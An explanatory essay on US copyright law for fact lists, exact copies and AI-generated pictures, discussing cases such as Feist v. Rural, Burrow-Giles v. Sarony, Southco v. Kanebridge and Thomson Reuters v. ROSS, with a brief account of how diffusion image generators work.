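# Copyright in lists of facts, exact copies and AI outputs

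## What copyright protects and who counts as an author

Copyright is the exclusive right, for a limited time, to copy, publish and sell a work such as a novel, a song, a photograph or a computer program. In the United States, the Constitution lets Congress grant "Authors" the exclusive right to "their respective Writings", and the Copyright Act of 1976 protects "original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A work is fixed once its author has written it down, recorded it or saved it in some other lasting form. Copyright arises at that moment, without an application or a fee.

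Labour and expense do not entitle a work to copyright. US courts have denied copyright to plain lists of facts and exact copies of existing pictures, including some that took a lot of work to make. More recently, the U.S. Copyright Office (the federal agency that registers copyright claims) and the courts that review its decisions have denied it to pictures generated by AI systems. Lawyers argue both kinds of case using the same few concepts, several of which date from the nineteenth century.

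### Expression, ideas and facts

Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, lines or sounds an author uses to set out an idea or a fact. Section 102(b) of the Act denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however a work describes it. CALI's *Requirements for Copyrightability under the 1976 Act*, a chapter of a law-school casebook, calls this distinction perhaps the most important principle of copyright law.

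In 1985, the Supreme Court explained that President Gerald Ford could not stop others from repeating the bare historical facts in his memoirs, but could stop them from copying his "subjective descriptions and portraits of public figures". The Court had already given a practical reason for this rule in *Baker v. Selden* (1880). People publish books on science and the useful arts to spread knowledge, and that purpose would fail if readers could not use the knowledge without committing piracy. Copyright also excludes facts because the first person to report a fact discovers it rather than creates it, so nobody can claim to be its author.

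Having the idea for a picture first does not make someone its author. In comments that appear in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the law professor Daniel Gervais describes a customer who walks into a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset, with trees in the distance, and finds one that fits. The customer had the idea before seeing the picture, but the painter is still its only author.

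### Originality

The Act does not define "original", because Congress left that to the courts. The current definition comes from the telephone-directory case *Feist v. Rural* (1991) and has two parts. The author must have created the work independently, without copying it, and the work must show at least a minimal degree of creativity. Someone who types out another person's novel fails the first part. A standard calendar fails the second, even if the printer laid it out without looking at any other calendar. The Copyright Office will not register standard calendars, blank forms, short phrases or familiar symbols.

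Most works easily meet the originality requirement. The Court called the required level of creativity "extremely low", and unlike patent law, copyright does not require novelty. If two poets who know nothing of each other write the same poem, both poems are original and each poet can have a copyright. The quality of a work does not matter either. In *Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing Co.* (1903), a dispute over three circus posters, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes called judging the worth of pictures "a dangerous undertaking for persons trained only to the law". He reasoned that judges might have denied protection to Goya's etchings or Manet's paintings as too strange when the public first saw them, and would deny it to pictures that appealed to people less educated than themselves.

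The Supreme Court treats originality as a constitutional requirement. In the *Trade-Mark Cases* (1879), it derived the requirement from the word "Writings" in the Constitution, and five years later, in the photography case below, from the word "Authors". Congress therefore cannot give copyright to unoriginal material by statute.

A derivative work is a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation, a film of a novel or an engraving after a painting. Its author must add something to get a copyright, and that copyright covers only the addition. The older work stays with its owner, or stays free for everyone if its copyright has run out. In *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a federal appeals court upheld copyright in mezzotint engravings after old paintings because the engravings differed sufficiently from the paintings. The court said that even an accidental difference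 could count, such as one caused by a copyist's bad eyesight or a start at a clap of thunder, provided the copyist then adopted the result as his own. Someone who sets out to make an exact copy, a reproduction meant to add nothing, has no such difference on which to base a copyright.

### The portrait of Oscar Wilde

The Supreme Court first considered whether a picture made by a machine could have an author in a case about a photograph. In January 1882, Napoleon Sarony photographed Oscar Wilde at Sarony's New York studio, under an agreement with Wilde, and titled the portrait "Oscar Wilde, No. 18". The Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company copied it and sold or offered for sale 85,000 prints. Sarony sued, and the trial court, sitting without a jury, awarded him $600 for the plates and those prints and another $10 for copies still in the company's possession.

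The company appealed, and the parties submitted the case to the Supreme Court on December 13, 1883. The next day the *New York Times* ran a piece headlined "Did Sarony Invent Oscar Wilde?", which Carolina Academic Press includes in its volume of the case record.

The company raised two objections. The minor one was that the notice on the photograph, "Copyright, 1882, by N. Sarony", gave only the initial of his first name, which the Court thought was enough. The serious one was that Congress had no constitutional power to extend copyright to photographs, because a photograph was neither a writing nor the production of an author. The company argued that an engraver or a painter embodies his own conception in the picture, while a photographer only transfers to a plate the look of something that already exists, and the highest merit the result can have is accuracy. In the company's view, whoever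 discovered the chemicals or improved the apparatus might deserve a patent, but the rest was "merely mechanical, with no place for novelty, invention, or originality".

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884), Justice Samuel Miller took "Writings" to include all the forms by which "the ideas in the mind of the author are given visible ...", not just text. He reasoned that the first Congress had given copyright to maps and charts as well as books in 1790, later ones had added prints and musical compositions, and nobody had disputed these rights in nearly a century. He thought the statute of 1802 probably omitted photographs only because photography did not yet exist. He used a dictionary definition of "author" as "he to whom anything owes its origin; originator; maker".

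This allowed copyright in photographs "so far as they are representatives of original intellectual conceptions of the author". To decide whether Sarony's portrait qualified, Miller relied on the trial court's findings. Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume, draperies and accessories, and placed his subject to present graceful outlines. He had also arranged the light and shade and drawn out the expression he wanted. On those findings, the picture was an original work of art and Sarony was its author.

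All of these choices came before the exposure and none involved operating the camera, so Miller did not have to decide whether operating it could in itself be authorship. He also did not ask how much of the pose was Wilde's, because the trial court had credited the whole arrangement to Sarony.

He left open whether the company's argument applied to other pictures. He wrote that ordinary photography might be "mere mechanical reproduction" and that copyright might then offer no protection, but added, "On the question as thus stated we decide nothing." Later disputes over exact copies concern this open question. Litigants in disputes over AI images also base arguments on the case, most directly in *Allen v. Perlmutter*.

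### What registration does

Another reason Miller wanted proof of Sarony's choices was that nobody checked for originality when a claimant secured a copyright. In 1884, the claimant only had to deposit two copies and a title page with the Librarian of Congress, whereas officials examined an invention before granting a patent. Miller thought this made it all the more important for a claimant who sued to prove originality.

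Today the Copyright Office examines what it receives. Under the chapter of the Copyright Act on registration, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Notice, Deposit, and Registration*, registration is voluntary and "not a condition of copyright protection". An owner who wants to register a work sends an application, a fee and a copy or copies of the work. If the work builds on earlier material, the application must identify that material and briefly describe what the new claim covers. A statement that excludes material the applicant did not author is called a disclaimer. Under the Office's 2023 guidance, applicants must also disclose AI-generated material if the amount is more than trivial, and describe what the human author contributed. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, then either issues a certificate or refuses and gives reasons in writing.

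A registration certificate helps a copyright owner in court, but it does not conclusively prove that the copyright is valid. If the owner registers no later than five years after first publication, the certificate is prima facie evidence of validity, so a judge will presume the copyright is valid until the other side shows otherwise. A congressional note in Justia's *2024 U.S. Code* (2024) explains that this presumption "merely orders the burdens of proof", and that a copyright claim, unlike a patent claim, is not examined for basic validity. The certificate can also become unusable in litigation if the applicant knowingly gave false information and the Register would have refused registration had the truth been known.

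The owner of a US work generally has to register it before suing for infringement. An owner who registers only after the infringement began usually cannot recover attorney's fees or statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of actual loss, although the Act allows three months' grace after first publication. If the Copyright Office refuses registration, the applicant can still sue an infringer after notifying the Register, and the court can decide whether the claim was registrable. The Office's refusal to register an AI picture is therefore an agency's opinion on whether copyright arose at fixation, and a court may disagree.

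### How a text-to-image system makes a picture

The U.S. Copyright Office has been considering whether computers can be authors since 1965. Abraham Kaminstein, then Register of Copyrights, asked whether the work is basically human, with the computer "merely being an assisting instrument", or whether a machine conceived and executed the elements of authorship. The Office still quotes his wording. Applying this distinction to an AI-generated picture requires some knowledge of how the systems work.

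Most current image generators are diffusion models, according to *Premier* (2026), a technical paper on fitting such systems to their users' tastes. Aboulalaâ describes the method in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). Engineers add random noise to a large collection of captioned pictures and train a neural network to estimate the added noise from each noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats this many times. The user's prompt, a text description of the wanted picture, goes into the network at every step and steers the result. The output can be a picture that never existed before. Because the starting noise is random, a second run with the same prompt produces a different picture. Many different pictures can fit the same prompt, since a prompt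 may have thirty words while a colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels consists of about 3.1 million numbers. Some systems let the user fix the noise with a number called a seed, and on Midjourney the same seed and prompt return nearly identical images. Other generators build a picture piece by piece, as Shirvani explains in *Image Generation Models* (2026). They draw each piece from a range of likely ones, so their results can vary too.

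### Two separate questions

A claim to copyright in a picture or a text depends on whether the work contains any creativity and whether that creativity is the claimant's own. These two questions are easy to confuse. In Sarony's case the same facts settled both, because the pose, costume and lighting were creative choices and the trial court found that he had made them.

In *Nottage v. Jackson* (1883), an English case that the U.S. Supreme Court discussed at the end of its opinion, the judges accepted that a photograph had an author but held that it was the man who took the negative, not the owners of the London photographic business that employed him. The owners had arranged with the captain of the Australian cricketers to photograph his team, and sent the employee to a country town to do it. They registered themselves as the authors and sued over a pirated copy, but lost. One judge, Brett,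 looked for the "effective cause" of the picture, the person who had put the people in position and arranged the place where they were to be.

A list with no creativity in it fails on the first question, so nobody can own it. An exact copy of a painting may be very creative, but all of that creativity is the painter's, so the copyist's difficulty is with the second question. AI outputs are harder to place. The U.S. Copyright Office tested a prompt on Gemini, Google's chatbot. It asked for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in stormy weather, and then listed photographic terms. The picture included the glasses and the pipe but not the highly detailed wood that the prompt also requested. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, colouring, pose or facial expression. Gemini supplied these, along with a human hand to hold the newspaper, and a second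 run of the same prompt produced a much different picture. If a painter had chosen the details that Gemini supplied, hardly anyone would doubt that the picture was creative enough. The user's difficulty is with the second question, and unlike in the cricketers' case, there is no employee behind the camera who could own the copyright instead.

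## The telephone directory: Feist v. Rural (1991)

Rural Telephone Service Company was the only telephone company serving several communities in northwest Kansas, and a state regulation required it to publish an updated directory every year. Its white pages listed about 7,700 subscribers alphabetically by surname, with their towns and telephone numbers. Rural gave the directory away and earned revenue from yellow pages advertisements.

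Feist Publications also gave away directories and sold yellow pages advertising, but its books covered much larger areas. The directory in dispute covered 11 telephone service areas in 15 counties and had 46,878 white pages listings. Feist was not a telephone company and had no subscriber records, so it offered to pay each of the 11 local companies for theirs. Only Rural refused, and a district court later found that it had done so to extend its telephone monopoly to yellow pages advertising.

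Feist used Rural's listings anyway. It dropped several thousand that fell outside its area and hired people to investigate the remaining 4,935. They checked the data and looked for more details, so a typical Feist listing included a street address, which most of Rural's lacked. Even so, 1,309 listings in Feist's 1983 directory were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had inserted to detect copying.

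Rural sued, arguing that Feist's employees should have collected the information themselves by going door to door or surveying people by telephone. The trial court ruled for Rural without a trial, noting that courts had "consistently held that telephone directories are copyrightable", and the appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for eight justices, and the ninth, Harry Blackmun, agreed only with the result.

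### Facts, labour and arrangement

O'Connor started from two rules that seem to conflict. Facts cannot be copyrighted, but a compilation can be, even if it contains nothing but facts. A compilation is a work made by selecting, coordinating or arranging existing material or data. She thought it common sense that a hundred uncopyrightable facts do not become copyrightable when someone gathers them in one place.

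Justice O'Connor's solution was to ask what the compiler had created. The compiler does not create the facts. Census takers, for example, in a sense copy population figures from the world around them. But a compiler may choose which facts to include and how to order and group them, and copyright can cover those choices if they are original.

Some lower courts had instead rewarded the work of collecting. The Copyright Act of 1909 listed "directories" among the kinds of book that people could register, and these courts inferred that every directory qualified. They justified this with a theory known as "sweat of the brow" or "industrious collection", under which labour alone earns copyright. The best-known statement of the theory comes from a 1922 case about a jewellers' trade directory. The appeals court said that a man who walks through a town writing down the inhabitants' names, occupations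 and street numbers "acquires material of which he is the author". Under this theory, a later compiler could take nothing from his book and had to walk the same streets again, which is roughly what Rural demanded of Feist.

O'Connor rejected the theory because it gave compilers ownership of the facts themselves and made others repeat work for no benefit. She also thought it had never been good law. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Court had already refused to extend the copyright in news articles to the news they reported, although the Associated Press won on other grounds. By her account, most courts had read the 1909 Act correctly. Legal historians still argue over how much *Feist* changed. *Trends in Protection for Informational Works Under Copyright Law* (Bitton, 2006) challenges the common view that the change was dramatic.

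The Copyright Act of 1976 supported the same conclusion. It defines a compilation as material or data selected, coordinated or arranged "in such a way" that the whole is an original work. O'Connor reasoned that these words would be pointless if every way of arranging data counted. The Act also limits the copyright to what the compiler contributed. Lawyers call this thin copyright. A competitor may take the facts straight from the book, but not the creative selection and arrangement. The same limit applies to collections of AI-generated pictures.

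Feist did not deny that Rural's directory as a whole had a valid copyright, since it contained some foreword text and original material in the advertisements. The case depended on whether anything Feist had copied was original. The names, towns and numbers were facts. Rural had not selected them creatively, because it printed the most basic details of everyone who applied for telephone service, and the state regulator may have dictated even that. Alphabetical order was "practically inevitable" in a white pages directory. Rural had put in enough effort to make its directory useful but not enough creativity to make it original, and O'Connor could not imagine a work more likely to fail the test.

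She counted the four invented subscribers among the 1,309 and did not discuss whether those four were Rural's own creations. Rural had presented them as facts, and four made-up names and numbers would contain very little expression anyway.

### What Congress cannot change

O'Connor relied on the Constitution as well as the 1976 Act. She held that the white pages failed the originality requirement that the Court had read into the Constitution in the nineteenth century. To show that this requirement included creativity, she quoted the *Trade-Mark Cases*, which had confined "writings" to works "founded in the creative powers of the mind". The Constitution gives the purpose of copyright as the progress of science and useful arts, and O'Connor took this to mean that rewarding authors' labour was not the primary objective. As the Congressional Research Service (1999) explained, databases without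 at least modest creativity are not constitutionally eligible for copyright, so Congress cannot bring back sweat of the brow by amending the Copyright Act.

Szynol (2025), in *Copyright and the Myth of Creativity*, criticizes the constitutional argument, pointing out that the Constitution does not mention creativity and that the drafters of the 1976 Act left the word out because they feared courts would raise the standard. The phrase about creative powers gives O'Connor some support, but it comes from the Court rather than the Constitution. Szynol also argues that courts call almost any exercise of discretion creative. In a dispute over the Netflix series *Tiger King*, a trial court found some originality in the angle, lighting and framing of a video that the operator had made by leaving a camera running on a tripod. If that is enough, *Feist* excludes very little apart from lists like Rural's.

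### Two classified directories

Courts soon had to apply *Feist* to yellow pages, which involve more choices than white pages. The first of these cases concerned a directory for New York's Chinese-American community. Holley's summary of the 1991 case, *Key Publications, Inc. v. Chinatown Today Publishing Enterprises*, describes how a Ms. Wang assembled the directory for Key Publications. She collected business cards from firms associated with the community and from others she thought should be included, and the directory sorted about 9,000 listings into more than 260 categories. Galore Enterprises published a rival directory with 28 categories and about 2,000 listings, 1,500 of which also appeared in Key's.

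The appeals court held that Key's copyright was valid because Wang had used her judgement to make an original selection and arrangement, but that Galore had not infringed it. Galore's directory contained only about a sixth of Key's listings and grouped them under a much shorter set of categories. Key's copyright was too thin to stop a competitor from selecting and arranging many of the same businesses differently.

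The second directory was BellSouth's 1984 yellow pages for Greater Miami, which gave every business telephone subscriber a free listing. Donnelley, a competitor, wanted to find businesses that might buy advertisements. It marked up a copy of the directory with codes for each firm's type of business and the advertisement the firm had bought, then had a data-entry company type the marked-up listings into a database. Its salespeople worked from printouts of the database, and Donnelley then published its own Miami directory. Donnelley admitted taking the name, address, telephone number, type of business and unit of advertising from each listing.

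BellSouth won in the trial court and before a panel of three appeal judges, but lost when the full appeals court reheard the case. Judge Birch (1993), in *Bellsouth Advertising & Publishing Corporation v. Donnelley Information Publishing, Inc.*, went through the choices that the trial court had credited to BellSouth:

- BellSouth had chosen a geographic area and a closing date, but so had Rural, and any collection of facts has a closing date.
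- Its sales methods were ways of finding out facts, such as which firms would pay to appear under which headings. Copyright does not protect a method of collecting facts, even a creative one.
- It had listed types of business alphabetically, with the firms in alphabetical order under each. Birch considered this the one way to build a useful business directory. He therefore applied merger, the rule that expression is unprotected where an idea can be put in only one or a few ways.
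- It had chosen headings, but the evidence indicated that Donnelley had used its own, and headings such as "Attorneys" and "Banks" were too obvious to protect.

Judge Hatchett, who dissented, thought the majority had given the headings too little weight. BellSouth had sorted 106,398 listings from 32,559 businesses into about 7,000 headings, chosen from a much larger stock. Its heading book offered a retail bakery 20 possible headings, from "Bagels" to "Wedding Supplies & Services". Birch had reasoned that the businesses themselves chose where to appear by paying for listings. Hatchett answered that a BellSouth committee made the final decision on whether a requested heading was appropriate. He makes a good case that some of this grouping took judgement. But Donnelley said its two Miami directories had only about 4,000 and 4,300 headings, so even if BellSouth's system was original, it is doubtful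 that Donnelley copied it.

### One list in two versions

Suppose a town has 600 restaurants. One publisher prints all of them in alphabetical order with their addresses and telephone numbers. A food writer picks the 50 she likes best, groups them under headings such as "Where to take a difficult uncle", and adds a few sentences about each. A rival who wants to publish a restaurant guide may copy the following:

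| Part of the list | All 600, alphabetical | The writer's 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Each restaurant's name, address and number | Yes | Yes |
| The complete set of restaurants | Yes | No |
| The order and grouping | Yes | No |
| The descriptions | There are none | The facts in them, but not the wording |

The rival may photocopy the first list and sell it the next day, even if the publisher spent a year visiting every street. The rival may also take a closed restaurant's new address from the second list, use that list to discover a place worth visiting, or publish a different choice of 50 that happens to include many of the same names. *Key Publications* shows that sharing some entries is not enough for infringement, but no court has set a percentage that would be. The writer's protection also depends on how she chose the restaurants. If she had listed the 50 with the most seats, in order of size,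 she would struggle to show any creativity. Headings such as "Pizza" and "Seafood" would probably be no more protected than BellSouth's "Banks".

### The cost of compiling, and control by contract

The main objection to *Feist* is that nobody will pay to compile a list if competitors can copy it at once. Hatchett wrote that the *BellSouth* ruling reduced directory publishing to racing to a data-processing agency to copy someone else's book. Marybeth Peters, the Register of Copyrights, told Congress in *Statement of Marybeth Peters* that *Feist* had left unprotected some of the databases that required the most investment, and that the other laws protecting databases were all deficient in some respect.

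O'Connor accepted that the outcome might seem unfair to compilers, but replied that copyright promotes progress by letting others build on facts. The unfairness objection was fairly weak in this case, because state law required Rural to publish its directory and the company profited from the advertisements. The objection is stronger for a company that sells the data itself.

Congress could still have protected such companies through another kind of law, and O'Connor mentioned unfair competition as a possible basis. *Feist, Facts and Functions* cites Jane Ginsburg's proposal for a federal statute against copying, combined with collective licensing. David Carson, in *Statement of David O. Carson*, told Congress on behalf of the Copyright Office that the best approach was misappropriation, a claim against someone who unfairly takes what another has invested in producing. But according to FindLaw,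 Congress dropped a database provision from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 at the last minute, and later bills also failed. The European Union, by contrast, had created a separate database right in 1996.

American companies turned to contracts. ProCD spent more than $10 million combining over 3,000 telephone directories into a database called SelectPhone, which it sold on compact discs with a search program. Consumers paid about $150 for a set of five discs, and businesses paid more. To keep businesses from buying the consumer version, ProCD included a licence that allowed only non-commercial use. According to *ProCD v. Zeidenberg in Context* (2014), the box promised "unlimited use of all 80 million listings" in small print and mentioned the licence in even smaller print at the bottom.

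In 1994, Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version at a shop in Madison, Wisconsin. He formed a company that put the listings on the internet and charged less for access than ProCD charged its commercial customers. The trial court ruled for him, but the appeals court reversed. Judge Easterbrook (1996), in *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg*, assumed that the database had no copyright and held that the licence bound Zeidenberg anyway. The box gave notice of the licence, the software would not run until he accepted the terms on the screen, and he could have returned the package for a refund.

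Zeidenberg also relied on section 301 of the Copyright Act, which stops states from creating rights equivalent to copyright. He argued that if Wisconsin enforced the licence, it would give ProCD the protection that *Feist* denied. Easterbrook answered that a copyright is "a right against the world", while a contract generally affects only the people who made it. Anyone could still copy the 3,000 printed directories and build a competing database, and ProCD's rivals had done much the same.

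The main limit of this reply to the incentive objection is that a contract binds only those who agree to it. Easterbrook himself wrote that someone who found the discs on the street would not be bound by the licence, although copyright would still restrict copying the search program. By the same logic, ProCD would have had no contract claim against a stranger who copied the listings from Zeidenberg's website without agreeing to ProCD's terms. One buyer who breaks the licence can therefore release the data to everyone, and the compiler can sue only that buyer.

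The distinction between contracts and copyright is less clear in practice than Easterbrook suggested. If a company sells every copy under the same licence, almost everyone who obtains the data lawfully has to accept it. Thomas Field, in *When Easy Cases Make Bad Law*, came to agree that section 301 did not block ProCD's claim, but found this part of the reasoning inadequate. Easterbrook declined to hold that every contract would escape section 301. His assurance that the facts remained free also depended on their being available in printed directories. If one company is the only source of the data, a licence can restrict access to the facts themselves.

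Finally, a seller needs a chance to get the buyer's agreement. ProCD could require it on the screen each time its software ran. Rural gave away a printed book that anyone could open, and Feist used the listings even after Rural refused to license them.

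## Part numbers and Westlaw headnotes: Southco (2004) and ROSS (2026)

Southco, a manufacturer of rivets, latches, handles and screws, also had no licence to rely on. It published its part numbers in annual handbooks that any competitor could read. Kanebridge, which distributed a competitor's fasteners, copied 51 of the numbers into charts showing customers which of the parts it sold, often cheaper ones, could replace Southco's. Southco sued Kanebridge for copyright infringement in 1999.

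The Southco dispute went to the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, three times. In 2026, the same court ruled on Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. A startup called ROSS had used them to train an AI search tool. In both cases, people had followed detailed instructions to produce short, accurate pieces of text. The court denied copyright to the part numbers but upheld it for the headnotes, mainly because the headnote instructions left the writers some choices.

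### Reading a part number

In *Southco, Inc. v. Kanebridge Corporation*, Judge Alito (2004) explained how to read one of the part numbers, 47-10-202-10. The first two digits, 47, place the part in a class of captive screws, which stay in the outer panel when someone takes two panels apart. Other digits give details a buyer needs, including the thread size (632, meaning a No. 6 screw with 32 threads to the inch), the material (aluminium) and the finish of the knob around the screw head (knurled).

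To show how a single digit works, Alito imagined a code in which the eighth digit gives the material, with 1 for aluminium and 2 for steel. The eighth digit of 47-10-202-10 is 1, so that screw would be aluminium, and the same screw in steel would be 47-10-202-20. A customer who knew the system could work this out without a catalogue.

The numbers were valuable to Southco because manufacturers of computers and telecommunications equipment used them to tell subcontractors which fasteners to buy. Some manufacturers accepted equivalent parts, so subcontractors had a reason to look for cheaper ones. Kanebridge argued that it could not compete without telling subcontractors which Southco part each of its own parts matched.

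### Why the system's creativity did not reach the numbers

The trial judge first sided with Southco, reasoning that its numbering system was complex and "created out of nothing". In 2001, a three-judge appeal panel reversed the ruling. Alito wrote that opinion too, and pointed out that the system and the numbers were different works and that Southco had claimed only the numbers.

Southco then produced a sworn statement from Robert Bisbing, a retired engineer who had numbered a new class of screws in 1971. The class had 405 variations, and none of the company's existing numbering systems suited it. Bisbing had decided which characteristics the numbers should show and which digits should stand for them, such as the fifth digit for thread size. A second panel thought this might be creative enough for copyright, but the full court reheard the case and ruled for Kanebridge. Eleven of the 13 judges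 joined the part of Alito's opinion that denied the numbers copyright.

Alito accepted that Bisbing's work had taken thought. But once Bisbing had set the rules, each screw could have only one number, so whoever assigned it had nothing left to decide. Creativity at this stage would have made the numbers useless. Alito imagined an employee who marked aluminium with 13, its atomic number, instead of 1 because 13 seemed more fitting. Customers who wanted aluminium screws would be "befuddled".

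Southco did not claim copyright in its numbering system, because section 102(b) rules that out. This concession made it hard to argue that each number carried some of the system's creativity. Anyone who applied the system correctly to the same screw would write the same number, so a copyright in the numbers would have let Southco control the use of a system it admitted it could not own.

Southco relied heavily on a comparison with Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde. A separate opinion in *Southco, Inc. v. Kanebridge Corporation* objected to ignoring Southco's choices merely because they came before the part numbers, since Sarony had also made all his creative choices before his photograph existed. The opinion would have counted Southco's choice of characteristics, values and symbols, but it still denied protection to the numbers.

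The objection about timing is right, but the two sets of choices had different results. Sarony posed Wilde for one picture, and anyone looking at it can see the pose. Bisbing decided that a certain digit would show thread size, and a reader learns only a screw's thread size from that digit in any later number.

The majority's second reason was that part numbers resemble short phrases, which the Copyright Office does not register. Clayton's article on the case describes this reason as independent of the first. The Department of Justice had filed a brief supporting Kanebridge on this point, explaining that the Office had long refused to register any part numbers. Mark Davies, who argued for the government, represented ROSS in the same court 22 years later.

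### Estimated prices

Two other appeals courts had upheld copyright in lists that were also mostly numbers. *CCC Information Services v. Maclean Hunter Market Reports* (1994) concerned the Red Book, a guide to used-car values. Its editors predicted what an average car of each make, model, body style and engine type would be worth over the next six weeks in each region of the country. CCC loaded much of the book into its computers and sold the values to its own customers. The trial court treated the values as facts, but the appeals court reversed because the editors had weighed many sources and used professional judgement rather than looking up past prices or applying a formula.

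*CDN v. Kapes* (1999) extended this reasoning to coin prices. CDN published wholesale prices for collectible American coins, and Kapes, a coin dealer, used a computer program to calculate retail prices for his website from them. The court held that CDN's prices were original because its editors had created them by judging which data to use and how much weight to give it. Other editors could have estimated a coin's value differently, whereas the price paid in an actual sale is a fact that anyone can report.

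A rough way to separate these cases from *Southco* is to ask whether a second competent person, with the same information and instructions, would have produced the same number. Two Southco employees would give a part the same number unless one made a mistake, but two car experts could properly value the same car several hundred dollars apart. The comparison also suggests that a price produced by a fixed formula is not protected. The program that turned CDN's wholesale prices into retail ones added no judgement, however useful its results were.

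*Feist* still supports an objection to the price cases. People buy the Red Book to find out what a car is worth, not to get an editor's opinion, and an estimate that the whole trade relies on is close to a fact about the market. Courts that protect such estimates protect information that competitors may find hard to replace.

### How editors write headnotes

Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, publishes judicial opinions with its own additions. The Supreme Court held in *Banks v. Manchester* (1888) that nobody can have a copyright in the text of the opinions. The additions include headnotes, each of which states a point of law from the opinion below it and links to the passage that supports it. The Key Number System, Westlaw's index of legal topics, groups headnotes from different cases on the same subject.

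Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, describes the instructions that Westlaw's editors follow. A headnote must be clear and concise, include only the facts essential to the point, and stay within 800 characters where possible. Editors generally follow the court's language because accuracy matters most, but each headnote needs enough context to make sense to someone who has not read the opinion.

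ROSS began with three computer science students at the University of Toronto who had entered a competition to solve a problem with IBM's Watson computer. They wanted lawyers to ask a legal question in plain language and get relevant passages from opinions. ROSS already had about ten million opinions, but it needed examples of questions matched with good and bad answers to train its system. It asked Thomson Reuters for a licence, but Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor.

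ROSS then paid a company called LegalEase Solutions for about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". ROSS used these examples to train its system to recognise which kinds of passage answer which kinds of question. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. In its guide, LegalEase explained how to turn headnotes into questions, but warned the writers not to just copy and paste.

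### How 2,830 headnotes became 2,243

Thomson Reuters accused ROSS of copying 21,787 headnotes. ROSS's lawyer said this was 0.08% of the 28 million headnotes on Westlaw. Thomson Reuters asked for judgment without a trial on two batches of 5,367 and 2,830 headnotes. Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting temporarily as a trial judge in Delaware, heard the case.

Judge Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, left the larger batch of headnotes for trial. Thomson Reuters had argued that ROSS conceded the point by omitting these headnotes from a list of those that quoted opinions word for word or nearly so. Bibas answered that the omission might show that the headnotes differed from the opinions, but not that LegalEase had copied them.

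The evidence on the smaller batch was much stronger because it came from ROSS's own expert, Barbara Frederiksen-Cross. She had reported that the memo questions closely resembled the headnotes, while the headnotes differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas still compared the question, headnote and opinion for each of the 2,830. He ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes, where the question tracked the headnote so closely, and the opinion so little, that no reasonable jury could find otherwise. He left the other 587 for a jury, which would also decide whether some of the copyrights in the 2,243 had expired.

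The real questions and headnotes are under seal, so Bibas made up an example from a sentence in *Feist* that defines "original". His headnote begins "Originality, for copyright purposes", drops a parenthesis about copying from other works, and keeps most of the Supreme Court's other words. His memo question is the headnote with "Does" in front and small grammatical changes. The example makes the method clear, but also shows how little an editor may need to change the court's words.

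### The judge and the sculptor

In 2023, Bibas decided that a jury should determine whether the headnotes were original, which he thought depended on how far their wording overlapped with the opinions. As the August 2024 trial approached, he studied the materials again, postponed the trial and invited new arguments. He began his 2025 opinion by writing that "a wise man knows when he is wrong".

Bibas now held that the headnotes were original in two ways. As a compilation, they easily met the standard in *Feist* because of how Thomson Reuters had selected and arranged them. Each headnote was also an original work in its own right. Bibas compared the editor to a sculptor who decides what to cut from a block of marble and can own a copyright in the statue, though not in the raw marble. The editor similarly cuts a long opinion down to a point of law. Bibas concluded that even a headnote copied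 verbatim from an opinion was original, because the editor had chosen those words and left out the rest.

The comparison to a sculptor works well for headnotes that condense and rephrase, but it is much less convincing for quotations. Marble contains no expression until the sculptor shapes it, whereas an opinion is already a judge's expression. If an editor lifts out one sentence, the words and their order are still the judge's. Bibas wrote that the editor's cutting expresses "the editor's idea" of which point matters, but in a verbatim headnote the editor has added no words to express that idea.

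An editor who picks 200 sentences from a thousand opinions and arranges them by subject may well have a thin copyright in the collection, just as the food writer has in her choice of restaurants. That copyright does not by itself protect each individual sentence.

Little in the case depended on the weaker half of the comparison, because Bibas did not grant judgment on any verbatim headnotes. He selected the 2,243 headnotes because their wording differed from the opinions.

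Bibas's remarks on the Key Number System are harder to reconcile with *Southco*. ROSS alleged that a "rote computer program" made most of the decisions about organising the material, and that the main topics followed ordinary law-school courses. Bibas replied that neither point mattered, since there were many logical ways to organise the law and Thomson Reuters had chosen one. That is a good answer about the choice of topics, but if a program sorts headnotes into those topics by fixed rules, *Southco* suggests that the sorting adds no creativity. The Third Circuit did not consider this, because ROSS had not challenged the Key Number System's originality in its appeal briefs.

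### The appeal

ROSS asked the appeals court to hear the case before any trial. ROSS argued that headnotes "parrot judicial opinions" and that "industry conventions and functionality dictate" the editors' decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges Review of Key AI Copyright Questions in Westlaw Case* (2025). This argument closely resembles the reasoning that defeated Southco. If the guidelines and the opinion together determine the content of a headnote, the editor has no more freedom than the Southco employee who assigned a part number to an aluminium screw.

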